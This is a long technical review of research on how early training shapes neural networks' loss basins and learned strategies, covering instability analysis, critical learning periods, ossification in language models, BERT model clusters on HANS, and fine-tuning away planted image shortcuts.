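### Learning rate, batch size and warm-up

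Kwok and colleagues then varied the training setup for CIFAR-10 networks. Training became more stable with a batch four times larger, and also with a warm-up ten times longer, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, both made training less stable. A wider network with fewer layers was the most stable of all. Even when they combined this design with the long warm-up, a small push at initialisation produced a barrier.

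Frankle and colleagues had seen a similar effect of the learning rate in pruned networks. They trained each network fully, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at step *k*, and trained again. With standard settings, pruned versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were unstable when reset to step 0, but they were stable if the learning rate was ten times lower or if warm-up lasted for 30,000 of the 63,000 steps.

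This stability sometimes came with lower accuracy. The low learning rate reduced the accuracy of the full-size ResNet-20 from 91.7% to 88.8%. The warm-up version, which also had a lower peak learning rate, reached 89.7%. VGG-16's accuracy fell only slightly with warm-up, from 93.7% to 93.4%.

These heavily pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable, and stable copies also agreed more in their predictions. Two copies of the pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test pictures when unstable and on about 350 when stable, a larger drop than their lower error rate can explain. The full-size networks showed no such link between stability and behaviour, so a developer can't assume that settings which make stability begin earlier will also make a model's answers more repeatable.

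An earlier onset of stability doesn't guarantee a better outcome. If a setup favours a shortcut from the first steps, making it more stable may only mean that more copies end up with the shortcut.

### Networks that start from pre-trained weights

Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers were nearly stable from the first step of fine-tuning. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. Fine-tuning was far more stable than training from scratch when it started from the end of the first stage. Starting from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through that stage improved stability much less.

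The two tasks mattered as well. Going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than going the other way.

Language models didn't follow the same pattern, as more pre-training didn't reliably make fine-tuning more stable. The researchers took BERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training and fine-tuned each on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, including judging entailment, the checkpoint with the most pre-training produced the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on school mathematics problems. They suspect that long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they didn't test this.

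This fits the wide spread of HANS scores among McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs, which all began from the same pre-trained weights. Pre-training may have left the choice of basin open in such runs, and that choice is most sensitive to perturbations early in fine-tuning. In every setting Kwok and colleagues tried, earlier perturbations during fine-tuning produced larger loss barriers.

They also looked for a measure that takes less computation than the barrier. In image classifiers, the distance between two sets of final weights was a good guide to the barrier between them. In fine-tuned language models, distance and barrier had little or no relationship, so a method that works on small image networks may not work on language models.

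### Confinement without a loss barrier

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that after the barrier between copies has gone, a run still can't move freely around the basin. Training noise tends to keep it near where it is, even if the loss is equally low elsewhere.

The argument concerns curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move off the path. The loss can be pictured as a valley with a level floor and sides that are close together in some places and far apart in others. Noise constantly pushes the network up the sides. Where the valley is narrow, the same push raises the loss more, and the slope there also tends to move the network towards wider parts, so on average it drifts to them.

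A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let *y* be the position along the valley and *x* the position across it, and let the loss be ½*g*(*y*)*x*², where *g* measures the valley's narrowness. If noise of strength *T* moves the network quickly across the valley and slowly along it, the network's average motion along the valley is the same as if the floor had a height proportional to *T* ln *g*(*y*). A narrow stretch therefore acts like a hill, which Di Carlo and colleagues call an entropic barrier. This barrier disappears without noise. In ordinary training, *T* is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

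They tested the idea on image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10. They found curved paths between pairs of finished networks. The loss along these paths was no higher than at the ends, but its curvature rose towards the middle. They then placed a network partway along a path and continued training, moving it back onto the path every 15 steps. It drifted to the nearer end, even where this raised the loss slightly. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it drift faster, as the model predicts.

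Next they repeated instability analysis with ResNet-20, measuring both loss and curvature along the straight line between the finished copies. As they made the copies later in training, the bump in loss disappeared before the bump in curvature did. The same happened with a larger network on CIFAR-100. A run may therefore settle into a basin first and into a particular part of it later, and the usual test would miss the second step.

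The evidence for the second commitment is indirect. Di Carlo and colleagues measured only the curvature on the straight lines between copies, and measured the drift on a curved path between networks trained separately. An entropic barrier makes a crossing very unlikely but not impossible. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that such barriers might separate networks that generalise well from ones that merely fit the training data, but leave this for future work.

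Noise may send identical copies of a network into different basins early in training, then later help keep each copy in its basin.

### Small disturbances in language-model pre-training

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and fine-tuning. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied language models during pre-training. Their main model had 77 million weights and trained for 5,000 steps. At each of ten checkpoints, they copied the model, made one small change to the copy, and trained both versions on the same text for at least another 200 steps. They changed either the weights or the running averages of past gradients that the Adam optimiser uses to compute each update.

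The effect depended greatly on the checkpoint. At step 2,000, the researchers changed the weights by one part in 100,000. After 200 more steps, the two versions predicted a different next token (a word or part of a word) 35.7% of the time and gave different answers to 16.2% of the questions in standard tests, although their loss was nearly the same. In one test of 200 questions, 28 answers changed while the accuracy stayed at 56%. The same change at step 4,000 altered no answers in that test. Changes to Adam's memory had effects of similar size, so the weights in a checkpoint aren't always enough to reproduce what a run will do next.

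Step 2,000 is 40% of the way through this run, much later than the point at which the image classifiers became stable. But the two findings rest on different measurements. Liu and colleagues didn't report loss barriers, so the two versions may still have been in one basin. They also followed the versions for at most 2,000 steps, which may not have reached the end of training. A model's top prediction can also change when two tokens were almost equally likely, so this amount of disagreement doesn't imply a change of strategy.

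The results also come from few independent runs. The study compares 364 pairs of continued runs, but nearly all branch from three seeds of the small model and one run of OLMo-1B, which has about 1.5 billion weights. The most sensitive checkpoint selected was at step 2,000 for one seed, 1,500 for another and 3,500 for the third. The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B, which had already been pre-trained. After 1,000 steps, its paired runs disagreed on only 2.3% of next tokens, compared with about 27% for the small model when started from its sensitive checkpoint.

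Damping the updates during the sensitive stretches reduced the sensitivity. In the small model, it cut the disagreement from 35.7% to 0.83%, but the validation loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03. Timing the damping by the size of the gradients instead reduced the disagreement about as much, to 0.76%.

The part of the study most relevant to someone examining an unfinished run is a score meant to identify sensitive checkpoints in advance. It uses the Adam update equations to estimate how much a tiny change in the weights would grow. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score predicts sensitivity, but their checks support this less strongly than that conclusion suggests. Across the ten checkpoints of one run, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with how far the updates of the two versions eventually diverged, while the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.98.

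They also tested whether the score improves predictions for a new seed. They fitted a predictor to two seeds and tested it on the third, first using simple measures such as the learning rate, update size and recent loss, and then adding the score. The score reduced the error for two of the four predicted quantities, by 4.0% and 6.3%, and increased it for the other two, by 4.1% and 3.4%. With only three seeds, their significance test couldn't have produced a p-value below 0.25 however well the score worked, so the result doesn't rule out a real benefit.

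A final comparison paired checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly the same learning rate and loss. Across ten pairs, the checkpoint with the higher score was hardly more sensitive than the other, with a median difference of 0.003 in how far the updates diverged. The difference between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of the first run was about 0.9. Most of the variation in sensitivity seems to come from the stage of training and the step size, which a developer can already read from the training schedule.

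## When better data can no longer repair a poor start

Different data may still redirect a run after noise no longer can. If the overlap rule works on nearly all of MNLI, reshuffling the examples won't change that. Adding examples on which the rule fails is a stronger intervention because it changes which weights give a low loss. A developer who dislikes where a run is heading might try this before starting again, but would need to know how late in training it still works.

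### Different data, different basins

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained two copies of an untrained classifier on different halves of a dataset, then looked for a loss barrier between the finished networks. ResNets ended in the same basin when both halves had the same mix of classes, even though the copies also received different SGD noise. A barrier appeared when one half held 80% of the pictures from five of the classes and 20% of those from the other five.

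The copies could separate even when the halves were balanced. With batches of 32 pictures and matching SGD noise, copies of most networks with more than one hidden layer ended up in different basins. Larger batches or lower learning rates could make them end up in the same basin. Hepburn and colleagues treat the difference between the halves as another source of gradient noise, which these settings reduce.

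The barrier can also miss a real difference. In networks trained on satellite images taken at different wavelengths, the loss hardly rose along the line between the two copies, yet the in-between networks performed up to 15% worse.

The copies received different data starting at the first step, so the experiment can't show whether new data would move a run that had already settled into a basin. One could test this by repeating instability analysis and giving one copy new data from step *k* onwards. Critical-period experiments change the data partway through training, but they measure final accuracy rather than barriers.

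### The blur experiment

The idea of a critical period comes from biology. Covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently damage its sight in that eye, while covering it later does much less harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, designed a similar experiment for neural networks:

1. Train a network on defective data for the first *n* epochs.
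2. Switch to good data and train for a fixed number of further epochs.
3. Repeat with different values of *n*, and plot final accuracy against *n*.

If accuracy stays the same as *n* grows, good data repairs the damage however late it is introduced. If accuracy falls, the network has a critical period.

Achille and colleagues trained an image classifier called All-CNN on CIFAR-10, first on blurred pictures and then for 160 epochs on sharp ones. They made the blurred pictures by shrinking the originals from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times the error of a network trained only on sharp pictures. Every network had the same number of epochs on sharp pictures, so the lower accuracy wasn't due to less training on them.

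Other defects had different effects:

| Early defect | What the network could still learn | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Coarse shapes and colours | Severe |
| Random noise instead of pictures | Nothing about real pictures | Moderate |
| Upside-down pictures | Fine detail, in the wrong orientation | Almost none |
| Class labels swapped around | Everything except the right class names | Almost none |

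Noise did less harm than blurred pictures, although it contains less information. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns, falsely, that pictures have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures.

They also blurred the pictures for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, and a blur late in training did little or no harm. Sharp pictures followed the blur, however, so a permanent switch to bad data late in training could still have changed the network.

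A critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, though over a longer timescale, so the simpler explanation of a falling learning rate does not fully account for it. When the rate fell by 3% each epoch, it was about a twentieth of its starting value after 100 epochs of blur, and the network might have been taking steps too small to recover. Critical periods also appeared in other network designs and with the Adam optimiser, and the damage was greater in deeper networks.

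### Fisher information

To see what changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues tracked Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on the exact values of its weights. They summed it over all the weights:

tr F = E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y</sub> ‖∇<sub>w</sub> log p<sub>w</sub>(y|x)‖²

Here p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights *w* gives to label *y* for picture *x*. For each picture, one draws a label from the network's own probabilities (not the correct label), computes the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights, and squares the gradient's length. E is the average over pictures and labels. When this average is low, small changes to the weights barely affect the predictions.

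In normal training, Fisher information rose sharply and then fell as accuracy levelled off, though accuracy was still improving slightly. Networks were most vulnerable to blur around the time Fisher information peaked.

Fisher information also showed where in the network the learning took place. When All-CNN trained on sharp pictures, its middle layers held most of the Fisher information. After 100 epochs of training on blurred pictures, the top layers held more of it, and switching to sharp pictures barely changed this. When the blurred period was shorter, some of the information moved back to the middle layers after the switch.

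### Early weight decay and learning rate

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern for regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage a network from merely fitting its training set. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and turned weight decay on or off at different times. Stopping it after about 100 epochs did not reduce accuracy, but starting it 50 epochs late raised the test error from 5% to 7%. This happened even though the late-starting network then minimised the same loss as one that had used weight decay throughout.

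In another experiment, applying weight decay for only 50 epochs improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at the start of training, 1.39 points when it began at epoch 25, and 0.24 points when it began at epoch 50. The timing of data augmentation mattered less.

Early weight decay may have helped partly because there was more of it. Weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate proportional to the learning rate, which again fell by 3% each epoch. By this measure, the first 50 epochs supplied about 78% of the weight decay in a full run, and the next 50 supplied 17%. A second schedule, in which the learning rate dropped in steps, gave similar results but also put most of the weight decay near the start. A test with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the networks never reached good accuracy.

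Turning weight decay off after the early period still changed the networks' final weights, but not their accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early regularisation steers a run towards a region with many equally good solutions. Their tests support this only for images like those in the training data.

Their results also make Fisher information hard to use as a warning sign. Across their networks, a higher peak in Fisher information correlated with better test accuracy, at 0.92. But in the blur experiment, the damaged networks had more Fisher information than the healthy ones. Someone who found a high value in a checkpoint therefore couldn't tell whether it was a good or bad sign without knowing its cause.

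Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* that the early learning rate can affect the shape of the loss surface a network encounters for the rest of the run. Curvature tends to grow early in training. When a network trains on the whole dataset at once with learning rate η, its steps become unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Jastrzębski and colleagues call the point where a run first reaches its stability limit the break-even point, and argue that training afterwards avoids regions of higher curvature. A higher learning rate lowers the limit, so it should keep the run in flatter regions.

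For a small network on CIFAR-10, the highest curvature was 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 211 with a rate of 0.01. The formula gives similar values, 20 and 200, even though it ignores the noise from the small batches used in training. Curvature peaked when the network had reached about 60% accuracy on its training set. Because the experiment compared runs with different learning rates, we can't tell from it whether changing the rate later would undo the effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues leave the link to generalisation for future work.

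### What the early weights contain

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos studied what a network gains from its first few hundred steps. They used heavily pruned versions of ResNet-20, which trained well from their weights at step 500 but not from their initial weights. Shuffling the step-500 weights within each layer removed the benefit, so having weights of roughly the right size was not enough. Combining the signs of the step-500 weights with the initial sizes didn't help either, but combining the initial signs with the step-500 sizes kept part of the benefit.

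They then replaced the first 500 steps, about 1.25 epochs, with other kinds of training. Forty epochs of training to predict how far each picture had been rotated, without any class labels, worked as a replacement. So did forty epochs on blurred pictures with correct labels. Random labels didn't help, and long training on them reduced accuracy.

Blur was harmful in Achille and colleagues' experiment but useful in this one, which tested something different. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos asked whether training on blurred pictures could prepare a network for pruning as well as a brief period of normal training. Blur can provide that preparation even if it also does lasting harm.

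The timescales differ as well. ResNet-20 settled into its basin by step 2,000, or about epoch 5, whereas All-CNN suffered severe damage only if the blur lasted for 40 to 60 epochs. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules weren't the same, but it suggests that a run can become stable to noise long before it stops responding to changes in the data.

### Why an early advantage can last

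Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) showed in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* how a critical period can arise in a network simple enough to analyse with equations. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their network had two separate pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs were added together.

Suppose a feature of the data has strength S, and the two pathways have so far learned amounts K<sub>a</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> of it. If pathway *a* has D layers, each with strength q<sub>a</sub>, then K<sub>a</sub> = q<sub>a</sub><sup>D</sup>, and its layers grow at a rate proportional to

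q<sub>a</sub><sup>D−1</sup> (S − K<sub>a</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The term in brackets is the remaining error, which both pathways share. The first factor depends on the pathway's own strength, so with two or more layers the stronger pathway grows faster, and extra layers increase its advantage. Once the two pathways together have learned the whole feature, the error is zero and both stop growing. If one pathway is blocked for long enough, the other can remove all the error, and the blocked pathway then has no error to drive its growth when the block ends.

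In simulations with four-layer pathways, Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, and the other learned every feature. A block starting at epoch 400 affected only the features that the network hadn't yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. The complete network gave the same outputs in the end in every case, even though early training had permanently changed how it did the task.

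Their second experiment is more relevant to strategy. They trained a network on 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers in a table, and it had to fill in the rest. Many completed tables fit those 2,000 numbers, so which one the network produces resembles a generalisation strategy. The correct table had rank 5, meaning that every row was a combination of the same five patterns. They had first trained the network on a different table of rank 10.

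If the switch to the new table came within the first 10,000 epochs, a three-layer network found a simple completion and predicted the hidden numbers well. After a much later switch, the network kept extra patterns from the first table and made worse predictions, even after 30,000 epochs on the new one. Starting with a simpler table of rank 2 did no harm.

The damage disappeared when the network was given 4,000 numbers, because the new data left much less room for a wrong completion. This suggests that late repair is most likely to work when the new examples contradict the old strategy. Adding more examples that fit both the old strategy and the desired one might do little, however good they are. A linear network filling in tables is very different from a language model, but BERT's improvement after fine-tuning on HANS-like pairs is consistent with this.

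### From lasting damage to a fixed strategy

The lasting effects of early defects in the blur experiments don't establish that early data fixes a network's strategy, because the experiments measured how many ordinary pictures the finished networks got right. A damaged network might follow the same rule as a healthy one but apply it less accurately. A network that fully recovers its accuracy, as those trained on upside-down pictures did, might still follow a different rule on unfamiliar inputs.

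The shift towards the top layers is a hint that blur changed the strategy. Achille and colleagues think blurred pictures leave mainly global features to learn from, which the top layers process. A diagnostic set of pictures with the overall shape of one class and the fine texture of another could test whether the strategy changed. If networks that started on blurred pictures classified by shape and the others by texture, early data would have changed the rule as well as the accuracy. Varying how long the blurred training lasts would then show when the change became permanent.

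It is also unclear whether blur sends a run into a different basin. Achille and colleagues doubt that blur traps the network in a bad solution, because the network would then either escape completely or stay trapped, whereas the damage grew smoothly with how long the blur lasted. They suggest instead that a run passes through narrow, steep stretches of the loss surface as it learns and can't easily go back through them when the data changes. No barrier measurement in these experiments supports either explanation.

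### Losing the ability to learn

A network might also fail to recover because it has become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of trainability. It would then keep its old rule even though the early data hadn't committed it to that rule in particular. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes loss of trainability from the critical periods in Kleinman and colleagues' two-pathway network, which occur because one pathway compensates for a defect in the other.

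Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or swapped labels learned the correct task afterwards, so a long period on the wrong data doesn't by itself prevent learning. In Golatkar and colleagues' study, networks could fit the whole training set and still differ in test accuracy, so the less accurate ones hadn't lost the ability to fit data. Linear networks also have critical periods, even though they have no units that can switch off permanently, which is a commonly suspected reason that networks stop learning.

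None of this rules out a loss of trainability after blur in particular. One test would be to train the damaged network and a fresh one on an unrelated task and compare their progress. If both learned equally well, the damage would have to be specific to what the damaged network had already learned.

### Ossification in language models

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) reports something resembling a critical period in language models. The researchers pre-trained models on ordinary text, trained them further on Python code, and compared them with models trained only on Python. Pre-training helped a lot when little Python was available. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as adding about 1,000 times the Python the model had seen.

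When trained on large amounts of Python, the smallest models, with about a million weights, did worse if they had been pre-trained. They stayed behind models without pre-training even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needs to get close to its best possible performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and compare pre-training to a bad set of initial weights from which the model struggles to recover.

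The researchers didn't try to fix the problem by adjusting the training settings, which they had taken from models trained from scratch on text. They also say that large models might behave differently. They measured only the loss on Python, so an ossified model could have learned code less well without having kept any particular rule.

*Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) suggests that ossification also occurs in models that predict molecular properties, because pre-training helped less as the fine-tuning dataset grew. This is weaker evidence, since the benefit of pre-training would shrink with more fine-tuning data even if the pre-trained model could still adapt freely.

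Neither study introduced the new data at different points in training, so neither can locate a critical period. Estimates from image classifiers may not apply to other models. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists early phases lasting 10 to 100 epochs for CIFAR networks. For language models, it lists a "parameter bifurcation period", which Nicolini and colleagues reported in 2024, that takes up 30% to 50% of training. These phases are defined differently, and the parameter bifurcation period is not necessarily a critical period.

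A direct test would introduce the same data at different points in pre-training. For example, a developer could give several copies of a model the same number of examples of refusing harmful requests, starting at the beginning for one copy and halfway through for another. All the copies would then need the same further training on ordinary text, since a model may follow recent examples more closely just because it has had less time to forget them. Finally, the developer could test the copies on unfamiliar requests to see whether the timing had changed the rule the model uses to decide what to refuse, or only how often it refuses requests like those in its training data.

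## Whether networks in different basins use different strategies

The second claim in the chain is that a network's basin determines its strategy. If it does, a run that settles into a basin early has also settled on a rule early. The critical-period experiments measured the accuracy of damaged networks, from which we can infer little about the rules they followed or the basins they ended in. The main evidence for this claim comes from Juneja and colleagues, who measured the loss between pairs of BERT models and then compared the models on diagnostic sets.

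### Lines between BERT models

They started with McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, which differ only in their fine-tuning seed. They took the five best and the five worst of these models on the HANS sentence pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. For each pair of models, they mixed the two sets of weights in steps of one tenth and measured each mixture's loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples.

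There was usually no loss barrier between two good models or between two bad ones, but the loss rose between a good model and a bad one. This test used only familiar sentence pairs, yet it separated models that differ mainly on unfamiliar ones.

To extend this to all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure of how separate two models are. They began with a standard one, the barrier height:

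BH(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>) = max<sub>α</sub> [L(αθ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>2</sub>) − αL(θ<sub>1</sub>) − (1 − α)L(θ<sub>2</sub>)]

Here θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and α runs from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues subtracted the same average at every point on the line. This formula instead subtracts the loss expected at each point, so a steady slope between a better and a worse model counts as zero.

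Their own measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

CG(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>) = max<sub>γ,β</sub> BH(γθ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − γ)θ<sub>2</sub>, βθ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − β)θ<sub>2</sub>)

where γ and β, also between 0 and 1, mark the two ends of the stretch. An invented example shows how the two measures can differ:

| Position on the line | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
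|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both models have a loss of 0.50 and no mixture of them has a higher loss, so the barrier height is zero. But on the stretch from ¼ to ¾, the loss starts and ends at 0.40 and reaches 0.48 in the middle, which gives a convexity gap of 0.08. Each model is close to a low point, and a ridge separates the two. Juneja and colleagues wanted a basin to be a set of models that can all reach the same low points in a straight line without climbing, and by that standard these two models belong to different basins.

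A group of models may not average well together even if the gap between every pair is small. The researchers mapped the loss on planes through three models and found that it rose in the middle even when all three came from the same end of the HANS ranking, though less than when the models came from both ends.

### Two clusters on MNLI

They then ran a clustering algorithm that groups models with small gaps between them. It used only the loss on MNLI validation data, not HANS scores, and found one cluster of 12 models and a larger one containing the rest.

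On average, the models in the larger cluster correctly rejected 30.1% of the overlap pairs, and those in the smaller cluster rejected 9.6%. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 16%. Gaps measured on the training data instead of the validation data also correlated with HANS scores.

Juneja and colleagues describe models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and models in the larger cluster as aware of syntax, though the latter still fail on most of these pairs. These syntax-aware models also tend to acquire the constituent shortcut, which misuses a sentence's grammatical units and so requires a model to recognise them. Models that avoided this shortcut mostly fell in the smaller cluster and tended to do worse on MNLI, so the researchers suspect that these models avoided it because they had failed to learn syntax.

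However, the bag-of-words description can't be complete. Every word of the hypothesis in a constituent pair also appears in the premise, so a pure overlap rule would fail on these pairs too. The models in the smaller cluster must be doing something else on the constituent pairs they get right. They may be reacting to single words such as "if" or "unless", which a network can detect without using syntax, but this is a guess.

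Juneja and colleagues found that a model's sharpness predicted its HANS score poorly, and that cluster membership predicted it much better. They measured sharpness by searching a tiny region around each model's weights for the highest loss. Many researchers have thought that networks generalise better in wide, flat parts of the loss surface, though the idea is controversial. If models that rely on the overlap rule were simply in sharper places, the loss would climb quickly as their weights moved away, which might explain the barriers without separate basins.

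### Paraphrases and acceptable sentences

They repeated the analysis on two other tasks. In the first, they fine-tuned 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of about 400,000 question pairs, to predict whether the two questions in each pair have the same meaning. In the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, the word order of such questions is scrambled, so two questions with the same words may have different meanings. The models again formed two clusters, and the larger one did better on the scrambled questions.

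The other task used CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics papers. A model has to accept "Betsy buttered the toast" and reject "Betsy buttered at the toast". The sentences in the diagnostic set come from papers not used for training, so a model can't rely on constructions it learned from the training papers. Of 48 models, 47 had almost no barriers between them. Barriers separated the remaining model from the others, and it also had the best score on the diagnostic set.

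This is only one model, and if barriers had nothing to do with generalisation, it would still have the best of 48 scores about 2% of the time, and either the best or the worst about 4%. Juneja and colleagues also chose the training script for this task because it produced more pronounced barriers than the script they used for the other two tasks. The isolated model had the best score, whereas the smaller cluster generalised worse on the other tasks, so a developer couldn't assume that a model outside the main group generalises badly.

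All three tasks are classification tasks, and two involve judging how two sentences are related. The researchers suggest looking for similar clusters in models that generate text, using existing grammar tests such as tests of subject-verb agreement.

### How the runs moved during fine-tuning

Juneja and colleagues checked whether the models that rely on shortcuts just needed more training. They measured the gaps between the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked each model's position relative to the two clusters.

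Models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre as training went on, but models near the edge of the shortcut cluster drifted towards the other cluster. A developer who sorted these models by cluster partway through fine-tuning would probably have been right about the central ones and wrong about some at the edge.

The result supports the idea that a run's basin becomes harder to leave, but the test was milder than instability analysis because the researchers followed each run without restarting checkpoints with new SGD noise. Fine-tuning lasted the usual three epochs, so a model near the centre of its cluster might still have left it in a much longer run. The researchers also tracked each model's position relative to the clusters rather than the rule it followed on scrambled questions.

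### What else separates the clusters

The clusters also differ on familiar data. The table shows each cluster's average score. The last column gives the difference between these averages, measured in standard deviations of the larger cluster, and a minus sign means the smaller cluster did better.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
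| HANS overlap pairs (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| QQP, familiar questions (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP, scrambled questions (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA, familiar sources (MCC) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| CoLA, unfamiliar sources (MCC) | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

(F1 combines the share of true duplicates a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.)

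The clusters might only separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones, since better models also tend to do better on unfamiliar inputs. Juneja and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that every model in the smaller MNLI cluster is at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, but only 1.0 below it on MNLI. However, the cluster averages in the table differ more on MNLI than on HANS. Their better argument is that models that avoid the constituent shortcut tend to do worse on MNLI, which wouldn't happen if the clusters differed only in overall quality.

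The objection is hard to answer on QQP. The clusters differ much more in performance on familiar questions than on scrambled ones, and the researchers concede that word order may not be what separates them. They measured familiar performance on the same data they used to form the clusters, which could exaggerate its importance. QQP is also the task on which they tracked the models through fine-tuning, so the evidence that runs stay in their clusters comes from a task where the link between cluster and strategy is uncertain.

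Cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the MNLI models' HANS scores. The 88 models in the larger cluster averaged 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points, and the 12 in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Most of the variation is therefore between models in the larger cluster. A model's exact position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS score better, with an absolute correlation of 0.65 even when the researchers used half as many MNLI examples to measure the gaps. Barrier height, a simpler measure, gave 0.49.

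Plain distance between the weights worked about as well as the convexity gap. Perhaps basins keep models apart, and strategy is actually associated with distance. Or there may be no separate basins, only one round hump with the models spread around its edge. Distance alone would then determine the size of every gap. Juneja and colleagues think a single hump is unlikely because distance rose faster with the gap within clusters than between them.

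RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design but longer pre-training and a slightly different objective, had barriers of about the same size and no clear clusters. It also did much better on the overlap pairs. The division into two groups may be specific to BERT, and longer pre-training may remove it.

### Planted shortcuts in pictures

With BERT, researchers have to work out afterwards which rule each model learned. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, avoided this problem by adding a shortcut, a simple cue to the class, to image data. In CIFAR-10, they drew a 3×3-pixel box on the pictures in a position that depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, both the colour and the position of the box depended on the class. In a third dataset, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing, always from the matching class. Networks learn such cues easily and tend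 to rely on them rather than on the real content of the picture.

Two networks are called mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. Suppose each training picture contains a box whose position indicates the answer. A network that ignores the box does equally well when the box is moved to a random place. A network that relies on the box does badly on that test, but still gives the answer the box indicates when the picture underneath is replaced.

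The researchers trained one network on pictures with boxes and another on pictures without them. There was a barrier on the straight line between the two. They could, however, join them by a curve

(1 − t)²θ<sub>1</sub> + 2t(1 − t)θ<sub>12</sub> + t²θ<sub>2</sub>

where t goes from 0 to 1 and θ<sub>12</sub> is a third set of weights, trained so that the loss stays low along the whole curve. Some continuous low-loss path between such networks must exist if they have enough weights, according to a result the researchers derive from earlier theory. What they found in practice was that a simple curve was enough and a straight line wasn't.

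They conjecture that whenever a barrier separates two networks, the networks are mechanistically different. For a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, they have a proof. For larger networks they rely on experiments, including one on fine-tuning that bears on the question of late repair. They took networks that had learned to use the box and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed in the same basin as the original and still relied on the box. With a large one, a barrier appeared and the network ignored the box. (When the box had been a perfect guide to the class, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates, because the network had learned nothing about the pictures and had to start afresh.)

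Clean data alone may therefore leave a shortcut in place. Lubana and colleagues tried to remove it with connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the usual loss. One forces a barrier between the new network and the old one, and the other makes the network's internal responses to pictures with and without the box more similar. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean pictures, for networks first trained on data in which 60% of the pictures had a box.

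| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Picture replaced, box unchanged | 83.4% | 8.8% |

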